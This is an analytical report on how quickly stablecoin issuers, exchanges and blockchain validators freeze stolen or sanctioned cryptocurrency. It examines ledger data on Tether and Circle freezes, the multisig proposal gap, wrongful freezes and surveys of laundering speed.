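# How fast illicit cryptocurrency can be frozen

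## How cryptocurrency is frozen and where time is lost

Cryptocurrency is digital money recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and that, for most coins, anyone can read. Payments do not go through a bank, and the sender cannot reverse one once the network has accepted it. Companies and governments still freeze stolen or extorted cryptocurrency, sometimes within minutes and sometimes long after the thief has moved most of it. How much they freeze depends on how quickly they act and which kind of coin the thief holds.

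### Coins, addresses and services

An address is an account on a blockchain, identified by a string of letters and digits. It can receive coins, and whoever holds its secret key can send them on. The blockchain shows every transfer between addresses but doesn't attach names to them, and anyone can create new addresses without permission.

A native coin is a blockchain's own currency, such as bitcoin or ether. The network's software creates it, so there is no issuer that can block it. A stablecoin is a token meant to be worth one dollar. A company issues it, usually against reserves, and controls it through a smart contract, a small program on the blockchain. Tether issues USDT and Circle issues USDC. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) puts these two coins at 86% of all stablecoins in circulation. A few stablecoins have no freeze function.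 The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, names DAI as one of them in its *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026). The report suggests that freezes of Iranian-linked USDT in mid-2025 may push sanctioned users towards DAI.

An exchange is a company that holds customers' cryptocurrency and trades it for other coins or ordinary money. A customer who deposits coins gives up control of them, because the exchange has the keys and records the customer's balance in its own books.

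A mixer pools many users' coins to hide which deposit funded which withdrawal. The best known is Tornado Cash, which the US Treasury sanctioned in 2022 and took off its list in 2025. A coinjoin combines many people's coins in one bitcoin transaction so that their origins are hard to tell apart. A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another, often by locking coins on one side and creating a matching token on the other. A different party may control the matching token, which affects who can freeze it. FATF warns that an issuer's power to freeze may weaken when copies of its stablecoin circulate on other blockchains.

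### Who can stop the funds

The issuer of a stablecoin can freeze its own token at any address, even without knowing whose address it is. It adds the address to a list in the token's smart contract, which then rejects transfers of the token out of that address. Tether's freezes take effect from the next block, though a frozen address can still receive USDT. An issuer cannot freeze cryptocurrency it did not issue, so if a thief has already swapped USDT for ether, Tether cannot freeze the ether.

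An issuer could also use an allowlist, which lets only pre-approved addresses hold the token. A thief's new address could then receive nothing, so response time would hardly matter. FATF finds that issuers more often use denylists, which block addresses reactively, and notes that allowlists may drive away people who do not want to identify themselves.

An exchange can freeze any coin deposited with it, including bitcoin, simply by locking the customer's account. But it cannot do so until the money arrives.

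On some networks, a governing body can intervene. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) cites a scan of 166 blockchains in which the exchange Bybit found working freeze functions on 16 and judged that another 19 could add one with fairly minor changes. VeChain, one of the networks concerned, disputes the description of its blocklist as "hidden", saying it came from a community vote. The paper's clearest example is the May 2025 theft of $220 million from Cetus, a trading service on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators, the operators whose computers approve transactions, held $162 million in place by refusing to process anything from two of the attacker's addresses. In October 2022, BNB Chain's validators halted the whole network after a $570 million bridge exploit, which stopped everyone else's payments too. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum,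 gives emergency powers to an elected Security Council.

A state can use designation or seizure. Designation places a person, company or address on a sanctions list, which in the United States is mostly the one kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). OFAC requires any US person who then finds they hold the listed party's coins to deny all parties access to them and report the holding. Writing about Iranian exchanges, OFAC (2026) says such an order covers property that US persons possess or control, or that lies within US jurisdiction. Seizure takes control of the funds away from the holder, usually under a court order. *Can crypto be frozen or seized*, by the payments company Banxa, explains that seizing bitcoin means getting hold of the keys.

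A state has the widest legal authority of the four but can seldom carry out a freeze itself. BlockSec's *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026), a guide from a blockchain security company, stresses that only Tether's key holders, not a court or regulator, can trigger a freeze in the USDT contract. US law now relies on the issuer's control. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin statute, requires issuers to keep the technical ability to freeze and destroy tokens, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

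### Frozen, seized and recovered

News reports often use "freeze", "seizure" and "recovery" interchangeably, although the differences between them can involve a lot of money. A freeze stops funds from moving but leaves them where they are. A seizure puts them under someone else's control. Recovery means the victim has them back. FATF's *Asset Recovery Guidance and Best Practices* (2025) treats asset recovery as a sequence that runs from tracing through freezing, seizing and confiscation to the return of the property, and a case can stall at any stage.

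Coins frozen under sanctions often stay frozen by design. A company holding blocked coins may release them to their owner only with authorization or once the legal prohibition ends (OFAC, 2021), and the procedure does not provide for paying victims. Stablecoin issuers can go further than freezing, by destroying the tokens at a frozen address and issuing new ones. On Ethereum, BlockSec notes, the new tokens go first to Tether's own account, so the victim receives nothing until Tether makes a separate transfer. In the Cetus case, a vote with 90.9% of the stake in favour authorised a change to Sui's software to retrieve the frozen $162 million, which then went to a multisig (an account that needs signatures from a set number of key holders) for distribution.

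The dollar amount frozen is therefore, at best, an upper limit on what victims will get back from that freeze. The general record of asset recovery gives little reason to expect that they will get the full amount. When FATF (2025) published its guidance, it rated more than 80% of jurisdictions as having low or moderate effectiveness in recovering criminal assets of all kinds.

### Where the minutes go

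Response time is the interval from a starting event to the freeze. The starting event must be stated each time, because the theft, the first receipt of money at a given address and the first alarm can be days apart. The interval consists of five steps: detection, tracing, request, decision and execution.

Victims and whoever monitors their systems are mainly responsible for detecting the crime, which can take longer than all the later steps combined. In March 2022 thieves took $625 million from the Ronin bridge, and nobody noticed for six days. Elem and Talmon say this delay limited how much could be recovered. Issuers and exchanges detect some cases themselves. BlockSec thinks Tether's own risk models lead to more of Tether's freezes than any other source, but this is an inference because Tether does not publish its reasons.

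*The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026), by the data company Bitquery, also suggests that detection is the slow step. Bitquery found that Tether had frozen all 180 of the USDT addresses that Bitquery matched to OFAC's published list, and concluded that delay elsewhere comes from not knowing which addresses to freeze. That seems plausible, but the finding does not prove it because it doesn't show how quickly Tether froze the addresses. Bitquery tried to time the freezes against the listings but gave up because OFAC does not publish the date it added each address.

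Tracing means following the money from address to address until it reaches a place where somebody can stop it. Anyone can try this because the ledger is public, but victims, police and specialist analytics firms do most of it. Outsiders can lose the trail inside an exchange, because transfers between two customers usually appear only in the exchange's internal records, and then only the exchange can continue the search. FATF also cautions that tracing tools use different methods and have trouble with the more sophisticated ways of hiding a trail.

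The victim or the police must make the request and reach someone with the power to act, possibly at night or on a weekend. FATF suggests that issuers publish a contact for law enforcement and staff it around the clock. A sanctions listing serves as a standing request to everyone within its jurisdiction.

The issuer, the exchange or the governing body decides whether to freeze funds, and sometimes a judge must decide as well. Practice varies more than the technology would suggest. Until recently, Circle's policy was to act only after a court order, which Weeks and Kharif write could come too late to matter. Tether needs no court order to freeze funds, but critics fault it for having no consistent practice. Both companies moved quickly in October 2026, when the exchange Binance and the US government asked them to. Even a court order does not always settle the matter. *Crypto giant Circle rebuffed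 efforts to help scam victims, police say*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that authorities in two US states complained that Circle snubbed orders to recover stolen funds.

*To Address Crypto Fraud Effectively, Learn How Blockchain Works*, a guest article in Bloomberg Government, defends a slower process at this step. It advises exchanges to insist on a valid court order to protect themselves and their users from improper requests. The concern is justified, because someone whose tokens an issuer has frozen by mistake often gets little help from the issuer. According to Mondaq, the issuer generally defers to the agency that requested the freeze and does not know the grounds for it.

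Only the party that controls the freezing mechanism can carry out a freeze. An exchange does so by changing its own database, while an issuer has to sign a transaction. In Tether's case, a gap between the proposal and the final signature has let some targets empty their addresses first. A quick freeze can also be incomplete. During an attack in November 2025, the Sonic network froze suspected attacker addresses within two hours, but 78.5% of the funds still left because the freeze did not cover every way of authorising a transfer.

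Elem and Talmon come closest to a general timetable. In 52 incidents that they checked by hand, a small set of key holders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain the damage, a delegated council 60 to 90 minutes, and a community vote days to weeks. But many of the incidents involved pausing a whole application rather than freezing an address. Only five involved votes, and several of those votes dealt with money that was already frozen. The measurements also start at the first credible alert or later, so a theft like Ronin's could count as a fast response even though six days were lost before the alert.

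### A race between the freeze and the swap

Elem and Talmon model the loss from an attack as a rate of damage multiplied by the time to containment. A small variation on that idea shows why minutes matter for stablecoins. Suppose a theft is worth *V* dollars, of which *S* are in stablecoins, and the thief swaps *r* dollars of stablecoin a minute into native coins. If the issuer freezes the address *T* minutes after the swapping starts, the freeze catches

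max(0, *S* − *rT*).

An issuer can freeze at most *S*, however fast it acts, because the other *V* − *S* was never in a coin the issuer controls.

Suppose a thief steals $100 million, including $40 million in stablecoins, and swaps the stablecoins at $1 million a minute. A freeze after 10 minutes catches $30 million, a freeze after 30 minutes catches $10 million, and a freeze after 40 minutes catches nothing. The table also includes a slower and a faster thief.

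| Freeze after | Caught at $0.5m a minute | Caught at $1m a minute | Caught at $2m a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | $40m | $40m | $40m |
| 10 minutes | $35m | $30m | $20m |
| 30 minutes | $25m | $10m | $0 |
| 40 minutes | $20m | $0 | $0 |

Before the deadline of *S*/*r* minutes, each minute cut from the response saves the same amount of money, whichever step it comes from. Suppose the 30-minute response consists of 12 minutes for detection, 5 for tracing, 3 for the request, 8 for the decision and 2 for execution. An issuer that had settled its policy in advance, and so needed no time to decide, would freeze $18 million instead of $10 million. A faster response that still misses the deadline saves nothing in this model, as when a court cuts its turnaround from two days to one.

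The model is deliberately simple, and some of the factors it omits would make freezing easier. It ignores later deposits at exchanges, where the $60 million that no issuer could freeze may arrive months later and could then be frozen. It also assumes that the amount held in stablecoins only falls, but thieves often convert other cryptocurrency back into stablecoins. FATF reports that North Korean launderers commonly convert stolen funds into USDT before selling to informal brokers, who tend to insist on stablecoins. This gives the issuer a second chance to freeze the funds if someone is still tracing them.

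The formula also does not fit thieves who wait. If *r* is zero for a month, a freeze in the fourth week catches all the money. Holders of illicit money do sometimes leave it untouched. In April 2026, Tether froze $344 million at two addresses that OFAC tied to Iran's central bank. According to BlockSec's analysis of the ledger, one of the addresses had never sent a payment.

When the money is spread over several addresses at once, the formula instead applies to each address separately, using the time taken to freeze that address. If the $40 million is split evenly over four addresses that each lose $250,000 a minute, freezing all four at 10 minutes still catches $30 million. If the tracers find two of them at 10 minutes and the other two only at 40, the catch falls to $15 million.

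## Ledger records of stablecoin freezes

An issuer's freeze is a transaction on a public blockchain, so anyone can count the freezes, date each one to the block and work out how much the address still held then. The ledger is the most complete evidence of how much issuers freeze, because surveys of hacks and case reports cover only the thefts that somebody chose to write up. But the ledger does not show why an issuer froze an address or when someone first raised the alarm, which makes the numbers harder to interpret.

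### How Tether and Circle freeze an address

Tether's published contract code has three functions for managing freezes, according to BlockSec. `addBlackList` freezes an address, and `removeBlackList` unfreezes it without changing its balance. `destroyBlackFunds` sets a frozen address's balance to zero and reduces the total supply of USDT by the same amount. Tether keeps separate lists on the Ethereum and Tron blockchains, so freezing an address on one has no effect on the other. Most freezes now happen on Tron, where sending USDT costs only cents.

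Tether destroys only a minority of the balances it freezes, sometimes long after the freeze. According to Bitquery's data from both blockchains, by 12 August 2026 Tether had frozen 11,045 addresses holding $5.85 billion and had destroyed $1.43 billion at 2,434 of them. On 18 June 2025 it destroyed just under $196 million at eight addresses in 24 seconds, its largest total for a single day. It had frozen the biggest of those eight balances 19 months earlier.

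Over the whole record, about a quarter of the frozen money has been destroyed. Some accounts put the share at more than half because they misread a BlockSec comparison of the $698 million that Tether destroyed in 2025 with the $1.26 billion it froze that year. Some of the destroyed money came from freezes in earlier years, including the $87 million balance that Tether froze in November 2023.

The ledger rarely shows whether a victim received new tokens after Tether destroyed a balance. In *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied freezes on Ethereum up to August 2025 and could identify only $24.8 million of destroyed USDT as part of a recovery by the issuer. In these recoveries, someone had typically sent tokens to an unusable address by mistake.

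Circle's USDC contract has similar functions for freezing and releasing an address, but *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, a report by the blockchain analytics company AMLBot, describes two differences. Circle does not destroy and reissue frozen coins, so they stay in the frozen address until Circle releases them. The contract also rejects payments into a frozen address, not only payments out of it.

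The second difference affects bystanders. According to Bitquery, people have paid $918 million into addresses that Tether had already frozen, and nearly three in ten frozen addresses have received such payments. The sender's software shows a normal, confirmed payment, but the money is stuck unless Tether intervenes. Some senders were presumably associates of the frozen party, in which case Tether's design caught extra criminal money. Customers and trading partners who didn't know about the freeze would have been better off with Circle's design.

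### The gap between proposal and freeze

No one at Tether can freeze tokens alone. The contract checks only whether a call comes from its owner's address, but that owner is a multisig. One signer submits a proposal on the blockchain, and the freeze takes effect only when enough others have confirmed it. BlockSec and AMLBot describe this multisig, while Bitquery writes that a single key held by Tether controls both the freezing and the destruction of tokens. The accounts are compatible if Bitquery's "single key" refers to the one owner address that the contract recognizes.

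A proposal to freeze an address is public before the freeze takes effect, and the address can still send funds during this gap. AMLBot's *Tether Freeze Gap Becomes Laundering Loophole for Criminals An Analytical Report* (May 2025) gave an example in which the gap lasted 44 minutes. AMLBot calculated that $78.1 million had left addresses during such gaps since 2017, $28.5 million of it on Ethereum and $49.6 million on Tron. On Tron, funds had left about 170 of 3,480 frozen addresses (4.88%) this way.

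Tether confirmed the delay and, according to AMLBot, defended it by saying that requiring several approvals prevents anyone from freezing funds unilaterally, and that this protection is worth some delay in a system of more than $100 billion. The protection matters because a single stolen key could otherwise freeze any holder's USDT. But it doesn't fully justify the public gap, because a multisig can also collect signatures privately and publish them together. That would still require several people to approve a freeze, without announcing the target in advance.

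Tether had still not closed the gap by 25 July 2026, when BlockSec recorded three freezes that took effect only after the targets had moved their balances. Wu and colleagues find that in January 2025 Tether began sending some freeze transactions privately to the operators who assemble blocks, so that outsiders cannot see them while they are pending. This does not hide a proposal that is already on the ledger.

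BlockSec's count is larger and more recent than AMLBot's, covering the 8,310 freeze proposals that Tether carried out between November 2017 and February 2026. In 449 of them (5.4%), money left during the gap between proposal and freeze. The total was $215.5 million, with $132.4 million on Tron and $83.1 million on Ethereum. The largest single loss came on 5 June 2025, three weeks after AMLBot published its warning, when $37.3 million left a Tron address in under four minutes.

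On Ethereum, Wu and colleagues find that $73.7 million left in the gap up to August 2025, which is roughly consistent with BlockSec's $83.1 million six months later. AMLBot's $28.5 million looks too low, since its data stop only about three and a half months before those of Wu and colleagues. The median delay in the cases that Wu and colleagues examined was 5.3 hours, so the 44 minutes in AMLBot's example is not an upper limit, although BlockSec once described it as one. BlockSec's later figure of 77 minutes is the median time from the proposal to the first transfer out, which is a different measure.

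Some of the money would have left anyway during the several hours between a proposal and the freeze. The fastest transfer in BlockSec's data came three seconds after the proposal and looks like an automated reaction, but a transfer made hours later may have been unrelated. The $215.5 million is therefore an upper limit on what people moved because they saw a proposal. It is a better estimate of what Tether would have caught by freezing immediately.

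A freeze can also fail after the signers have agreed, because the network still has to process it. Eight of Tether's freezes between October 2021 and February 2024 failed because Tether had not allowed enough computation to complete them. In another case, a fee that was too low delayed the freeze by more than three hours, during which 100,000 USDT left the address. Wu and colleagues found only nine cases in which USDT left within about four minutes of the freeze, and none for USDC. But the median amount in those nine cases was $3.8 million, roughly 50 times the typical transfer at earlier stages.

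### Escape share by response time

Bitquery has the broadest data on what happens before any proposal. It covers 11,085 freezes, slightly more than the number of addresses because Tether froze a few more than once. The count is reliable. Bitquery has 4,166 freezes for 2025, and BlockSec independently found 4,163 frozen addresses that year, three of which Tether had frozen more than once.

Bitquery calculated what an address held when Tether froze it by adding up every USDT transfer in and out until the block of the freeze. It could test this method because Tether's contract publishes the exact amount whenever Tether destroys a balance. Bitquery's figure matched the published amount to the cent in more than 99% of 2,288 such cases.

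Bitquery then sorted the addresses by response time, measured from the first receipt of funds to the freeze. The escape share is the fraction of the money received that had left the address before the freeze.

| First receipt to freeze | Escape share on Ethereum | Escape share on Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
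| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

On Ethereum, freezes made in the first week captured 59% of the money received. On Tron, even these early freezes captured only 28%, so Bitquery's summary that most of the money is still there within a week is true only of Ethereum.

In 2026, up to mid-August, only 20.7% of freezes on Ethereum and 18.1% on Tron came within seven days of the first receipt. The Ethereum share had peaked at 27.7% in 2023. Tether now freezes far more addresses, so the lower share doesn't mean it has become less capable of acting quickly. The 2026 percentages amount to roughly 560 freezes within a week, compared with 715 freezes at any speed in the whole of 2023.

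Bitquery concludes that how much money Tether freezes depends "almost entirely" on how fast it acts. The data don't support so strong a claim, because response time, measured this way, is also the age of the address. An address in regular use passes on more money in total as it ages, whatever Tether does.

Suppose a launderer's address receives $10,000 a day and passes each dollar on after a week. From the seventh day onwards it always holds $70,000. A freeze on day 7 would find an escape share of zero. By day 30 the address has received $300,000 and passed on $230,000, so the escape share is 77%, and by day 180 it is 96%. In general it is

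1 − *h*/*T*,

where *h* is the number of days the launderer keeps each dollar and *T* is the age of the address, once *T* is greater than *h*. Yet Tether would catch the same $70,000 on any of those days. The later freeze did let another $1.73 million pass through this address, but an earlier one would have prevented that only if the launderer had not simply opened a new address.

By contrast, delay does reduce the amount frozen at an address that holds the proceeds of a single theft. Bitquery's groups mix both kinds of address, probably in different proportions. An address that Tether freezes in its first week is more likely to hold money from a hack that the victim noticed, and one frozen after a year is more likely to belong to a business or a laundering network. Bitquery also counts ordinary spending as escaped money, because the two look the same on a ledger.

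The two middle groups on Ethereum are a further reason for doubt. Bitquery describes the rise in escape shares as unbroken, but these groups have nearly equal shares, at 71.9% and 71.7%. If delay alone determined the result, the second group's share should have been noticeably higher. The simple ageing model doesn't predict a level stretch either. The most likely explanation is that the groups contain different kinds of holder.

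Although most of the money sent to frozen Ethereum addresses escaped, Bitquery reports that none escaped from the median address, so for at least half of these addresses the timing of Tether's freeze did not affect how much was caught. Ten addresses received 29.4% of the money on Ethereum, and more than 97% of what each received escaped. Because of those ten, Bitquery does not treat the overall escape shares, 81.1% on Ethereum and 98.5% on Tron, as findings. It considers the comparison by response time unaffected, but that comparison also weights every dollar equally, so a few busy addresses could dominate a group there too.

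The distortion may be even greater on Tron. Bitquery's figures for payments received after a freeze imply that the frozen Tron addresses had received about $246 billion in total. Much of that must be turnover at large services rather than stolen money. Some of the frozen addresses belonged to Garantex, a sanctioned exchange, where the same dollars could be deposited and withdrawn many times.

For these reasons, Bitquery's table does not show how many dollars are lost per day of delay. A better approach would measure delay from the first alarm. Bitquery tried to measure it from the date each address became publicly suspect, but dropped the attempt because its database recorded when Bitquery had labelled an address, not when the suspicion became public. Another approach would be to look for delays that have nothing to do with the thief. BlockSec found that in 2025 Tether froze 932 addresses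 on Saturdays, 786 on Mondays and only 86 on Sundays. A freeze may therefore take longer after an alarm late on a Saturday than after one on a Friday. If the thefts are otherwise alike, the difference in how much Tether catches would approximate the effect of delay. The weekday counts alone are not enough to estimate this, partly because Tether seems to freeze many addresses in batches. Of the 151 freezes BlockSec found in the second half of June 2025, 63 were on 20 June.

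### Late detection compared with the multisig gap

Wu and colleagues provide the best comparison of money that leaves during the multisig gap with money that leaves earlier. They grouped transfers that followed one another within 107 seconds and kept only groups that moved at least $1,000 and at least a tenth of what the address had available. Then they measured how long before the freeze each group occurred. The table covers 1,990 USDT addresses and 123 USDC addresses on Ethereum.

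| Time before the freeze | USDT moved out | USDC moved out |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 minutes | $25.7m | $0 |
| 4 minutes to 26.5 hours | $150.9m | $30.2m |
| 26.5 hours to 88 days | $1,551.6m | $76.1m |
| More than 88 days | $2,015.5m | $13.1m |

Between 26.5 hours and 88 days before the freeze, $1.55 billion in USDT left these addresses. That is about 20 times the $73.7 million that left during the multisig gap, and more than the $1.41 billion that Tether froze there.

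Wu and colleagues call these outflows evasion, which goes further than the evidence allows because they cannot observe whether the holder expected a freeze. They set aside transfers made more than 88 days before a freeze because the connection is weak, but a bill paid two months before a freeze falls within that limit and has an equally weak connection. Money that passed through two frozen addresses is also counted twice, which could have a large effect. Bitquery traced the money that escaped from the addresses Tether froze quickly and found that $628.6 million went to other addresses that Tether froze later, 2.4 times the amount that reached all the exchanges it could identify.

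The $1.55 billion is therefore a generous upper limit on what faster detection could have saved. Even if only a tenth of it was avoidable loss, that would still be twice the amount that left during the multisig gap. Closing the gap would have added less than 4% to the $5.85 billion that Tether has caught on both blockchains, based on BlockSec's figure of $215.5 million.

There is still a good case for closing the gap. Somebody at Tether has already proposed freezing the money that leaves during it, so saving that money requires no further detection or tracing, and Tether can make the change alone. Earlier detection depends on victims, police and analysts as well as Tether.

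Circle's record suggests that the wait between approvals explains little of why some addresses are empty by the time they are frozen. A USDC freeze needs only one transaction, so there is no public waiting period. Yet 23 of the 123 USDC addresses (18.7%) were already empty when Circle froze them, compared with 7.3% of the USDT addresses. The USDC sample is small, and the cases may differ. Circle's practice of waiting for a legal order could also account for some of the difference.

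The share of empty addresses is much higher in BlockSec's data for 2025, at 33.7%. Those data are mostly from Tron and include addresses that never held any USDT, which Wu and colleagues left out. Freezing an empty address can still be useful, because any later payment into it will be stuck there. The owner can avoid this by using a new address, but payments still reach frozen addresses, so not everyone switches in time.

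An exchange may still be able to stop money that the issuer missed. Wu and colleagues traced $4.05 billion leaving the frozen addresses and found that $309 million of it went to exchanges that follow anti-money-laundering rules. Mixers and swap services that do not check identities received $40 million, about 1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the holders cared more about converting their money easily than about hiding it. That may be true of the money traced to known services, but 88% of the total went to addresses that nobody has identified or that fit none of the study's categories.

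### Requests and the T3 unit

Once an investigator finds the right address, the request to Tether can be quick. BlockSec reports that Tether usually accepts a verified message from an official agency, and that in urgent cases it has acted on an informal email and received the paperwork later. By April 2026, Tether said it had worked with more than 340 agencies in 65 countries. An officer new to such cases may still lose time finding out whom to ask and what to send.

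Tether set up the T3 Financial Crime Unit in 2024 to shorten this step, together with Tron and TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency for governments and businesses. The unit brings the people who trace the money together with Tether, which can freeze it and sometimes acts on the unit's findings before a formal police request arrives. By October 2025 the unit had frozen more than $300 million across 23 jurisdictions, including $9 million connected to the Bybit theft.

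That is substantial compared with the $853 million that Tether froze on Tron in 2025, by BlockSec's count, although the periods do not match exactly and some of the unit's freezes may have been elsewhere. But the amount frozen does not show how quickly the unit responded. Fewer than one in five of all Tron freezes in 2026 came within a week of the address's first receipt, so the unit has not made early freezes the norm. It may well have been fast in its own cases, but a growing number of older addresses in the total would hide such an improvement. Checking this would require knowing when the unit first heard of each case.

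Outsiders can't measure the request step across all freezes either, because they seldom know whether there was a request. Wu and colleagues could match only 26 of their 1,990 USDT addresses to OFAC's list and another 121 to court records. They found a pattern typical of phishing in a further 431 and no public explanation for the rest. BlockSec has described police requests as the most common trigger in one publication and Tether's own risk models as the most common in another. If the risk models are the most common trigger, a faster channel for police would speed up only a minority of freezes.

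### Wrongful freezes and releases

Issuers can act faster if they accept weaker evidence, but then they will freeze the funds of more people who have done nothing wrong. Bitquery counts 1,303 addresses that Tether froze and later released, about 12% of the total. They held $751 million when Tether froze them. The median wait for release was 386 days on Ethereum and 49 days on Tron. On each blockchain, fewer than a quarter of the released addresses were unfrozen within 30 days.

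BlockSec's much shorter median, 18.2 days, covers only the 150 addresses that Tether both froze and released during 2025, so it excludes any address that stayed frozen for more than a year. Those 150 addresses are 3.6% of the addresses frozen that year. *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, wrongly gives 3.6% as the share of all frozen addresses that Tether has ever released. The true share is more than three times as high.

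It is harder to say how many of the 1,303 were mistakes. Bitquery treats them all as people caught in error because labelling companies had only ever flagged four of them as illicit. Addresses that remained frozen were 12 to 19 times as likely to have a flag, but only 3.7% of them on Ethereum and 5.8% on Tron had one. Since most frozen addresses have no flag, lacking one is weak evidence of innocence.

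Tether also releases addresses for reasons other than correcting mistakes. AMLBot links the unusually large releases of November and December 2024 to the return of money to victims. In July 2025, after a customer of an exchange reported a hack, Tether froze $85,877 in the victim's own wallet to protect it. Releasing that wallet later would be the end of a successful intervention. The 1,303 releases are therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of mistakes Tether has corrected, and they don't include mistakes it has left uncorrected.

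Tether publishes no route of appeal for the owner of a wrongly frozen address, according to Bitquery. EMM Legal recommends contacting Tether and any agency that requested the freeze, because going to court will be slower. It also warns that Tether may destroy the balance while the owner is still contesting the freeze, which would leave only a claim for compensation. Some owners sue, including Riverstone Consultancy, a Texas company that brought a case after Tether froze about $44.7 million in April 2025 at the request of Bulgarian police. The company claimed that the police request had bypassed the formal international procedure.

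Circle freezes much less than Tether and reverses a larger share of its freezes. For 2023 to 2025, AMLBot counts 372 frozen USDC addresses holding $109 million and 7,268 frozen Tether addresses holding $3.29 billion, about 20 times as many addresses and 30 times as much money. In Bitquery's later figures for Ethereum, Circle has frozen 808 addresses and reversed 27.6% of those freezes, while Tether has frozen 3,068 and reversed 11.3%.

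Bitquery's count for Circle is hard to reconcile with that of Wu and colleagues, who found only 341 addresses up to August 2025. Either Circle more than doubled its total within a year or Bitquery counted differently. Circle's higher reversal rate does not show that it is more careless. A company that freezes mainly on legal orders will also release addresses when the orders end, and a company that never reviewed its freezes would have a reversal rate of zero.

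A freeze can also affect people who have no connection with the suspected money, particularly when the address belongs to a shared service. THORChain is a network that lets users swap coins between blockchains, and it holds the coins for these swaps in shared vaults. On 9 October 2026 Tether froze four of these vaults, which held 1.45 million USDT. Whale Alert's *Tether blacklists four THORChain vaults holding 1.45 million USDT* (2026) reports that THORChain then stopped all swaps involving Tron, as well as deposits and withdrawals by the people who supply coins to the vaults. THORChain's co-founder said that Tether had given no warning. Tether unfroze the vaults later that month.

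Advance warning would have let anyone with stolen money in the vaults withdraw it, so Tether had a reason to give none. Every user of the service bore the consequences, though the sum was small compared with other freezes. After the Binance hack the same month, Tether and Circle froze a much larger sum, about $2.4 billion, within hours. Daodu (2026) notes in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that not all of the frozen addresses belonged to the hackers.

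## Surveys of how fast stolen funds move

Surveys of hacks measure time from the theft and, unlike records of freezes, include the many thefts in which nobody froze anything. The most detailed come from Global Ledger, which sells tracing and screening software to exchanges. Its *How Fast Is Crypto Laundered?* (2025) covers 119 hacks from the first half of 2025, in which thieves took $3.01 billion. The *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) extends the count to 255 hacks and $4.04 billion for the whole year. *Crypto Hacks H1 2026*, by Sypalo and Syrotin (2026), two of the company's staff, adds 224 hacks and $1.32 billion from the first half of 2026.

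### What the surveys time

Global Ledger dates five events in each hack: the theft, the first movement of money out of the thief's address, the public disclosure, the first deposit at a mixer or an exchange, and the last such deposit. It stops tracing at mixers and exchanges because it considers anything beyond them unreliable. It counts a hack as fully laundered once all the money has reached a mixer or an exchange.

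This uses the word loosely, to mean that outsiders have lost the trail. The thief is still some way from having dollars to spend. An exchange that has just received the last deposit can still freeze it, and may be the first party in the chain able to do so.

Newspapers tend to repeat the records. In the first half of 2025, the fastest thief moved the money 4 seconds after the theft, and another set the record for full laundering, from theft to last deposit, at 2 minutes 57 seconds. In the second half, the fastest first movement took 2 seconds, but the fastest full laundering took 8 minutes 34 seconds. Global Ledger attributes the slower laundering to the size of the job, since the thief who set the first-half record had 5.6 times less money and moved it in a single step.

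A first movement may be just a transfer to another address that the thief controls. This hides little from anyone reading the ledger, but a freeze must then target the new address. Global Ledger compares the 4 seconds with the fastest public report of any hack, 5 minutes 1 second, and concludes that thieves can be 75 times faster than alerts. The two times come from different hacks, so the ratio does not compare a theft with its own alert.

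Record times also depend on single cases. The fastest public report took 5 minutes in the first half of 2025, 4 seconds in the second half and 16 minutes in early 2026. The 2026 record was therefore 240 times as long as the previous one, although the average time to disclosure had roughly halved.

Global Ledger gives 10 seconds as the fastest time from first movement to last deposit, and 48 seconds as the fastest from first movement to first deposit. The last deposit cannot come before the first, so one of these records can't mean what its label suggests. Perhaps the 10-second case had only one deposit, which was counted as the last but not as the first. GCFFC's *Global Ledger Publishes First-Ever Industry Report on Money Laundering Timing* (2025), a summary by an anti-crime coalition, repeats the 10 seconds as the fastest laundering time without mentioning that it is measured from the first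 movement.

### Averages and medians

The average time from theft to first movement was 15 hours in the first half of 2025 and nearly 19 hours in the second. But in 58% of the second-half hacks, the money moved within 15 minutes, so the median was below 15 minutes. A few thieves who waited much longer raised the average. For example, if nine thieves move the money after 10 minutes and one waits eight days, the average is about 19 hours.

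Another company's survey gives nearly the same median. Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies* reports on 60 attacks that the security company Blockaid studied from January to August 2026. In the 59 with usable timing, the median time to the first transfer was 17 minutes. Thieves moved the money within a minute in 13 cases and within an hour in 40. In the other 19, about a third, defenders had more than an hour.

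Elem and Talmon found that even a small group of key holders needed about half an hour to contain an attack, not counting the time before the alert. That is longer than seventeen minutes, so such a team will probably be chasing money that has already left its first address.

The averages are also unstable. ForkLog's *Analysts Outline Timing of Stolen Cryptocurrency Movements* quotes a Global Ledger report in which the first transaction came an average of 67.6 hours after the theft in the first quarter of 2025. The average for the first half of 2025 is 15 hours. Both can be right only if the first quarter had fewer than 25% of the half-year's hacks, or if Global Ledger dropped some slow cases. It did drop two hacks, worth a combined $125,600 or 0.004% of the money, from the half-year averages because of their irregular timing. Dropping them is defensible, but using a median would have made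 it unnecessary.

The time to full laundering averaged 8 days in the first half of 2025 and 10.6 in the second, but these averages can include only hacks that reached a last deposit. When Global Ledger finished its first survey, thieves had fully laundered the proceeds of 68 of the 119 hacks and had not touched the money from another 12. Over the whole year, they finished within a day in 28.2% of hacks, within a week in 41.5% and within 29 days in 50.4%, and took more than a month in 5.8%. The remaining 44% or so had no end date. If those are counted as slow, the median hack took between one and four weeks, probably close to four, compared with the published average of 9.3 days.

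Global Ledger warns that averages give compliance teams a false sense of having time. That is true for the fastest hacks, but averages tend to understate the time available for most of the stolen money, because large thefts take longer to launder. The first survey's best-known finding is that in 27 hacks (22.7%), thieves had fully laundered the proceeds before the public heard of the hack. Those hacks involved a little over $34 million in total, or 1.1% of what thieves stole in that half-year, and averaged about $1.3 million each.

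### Disclosure is not detection

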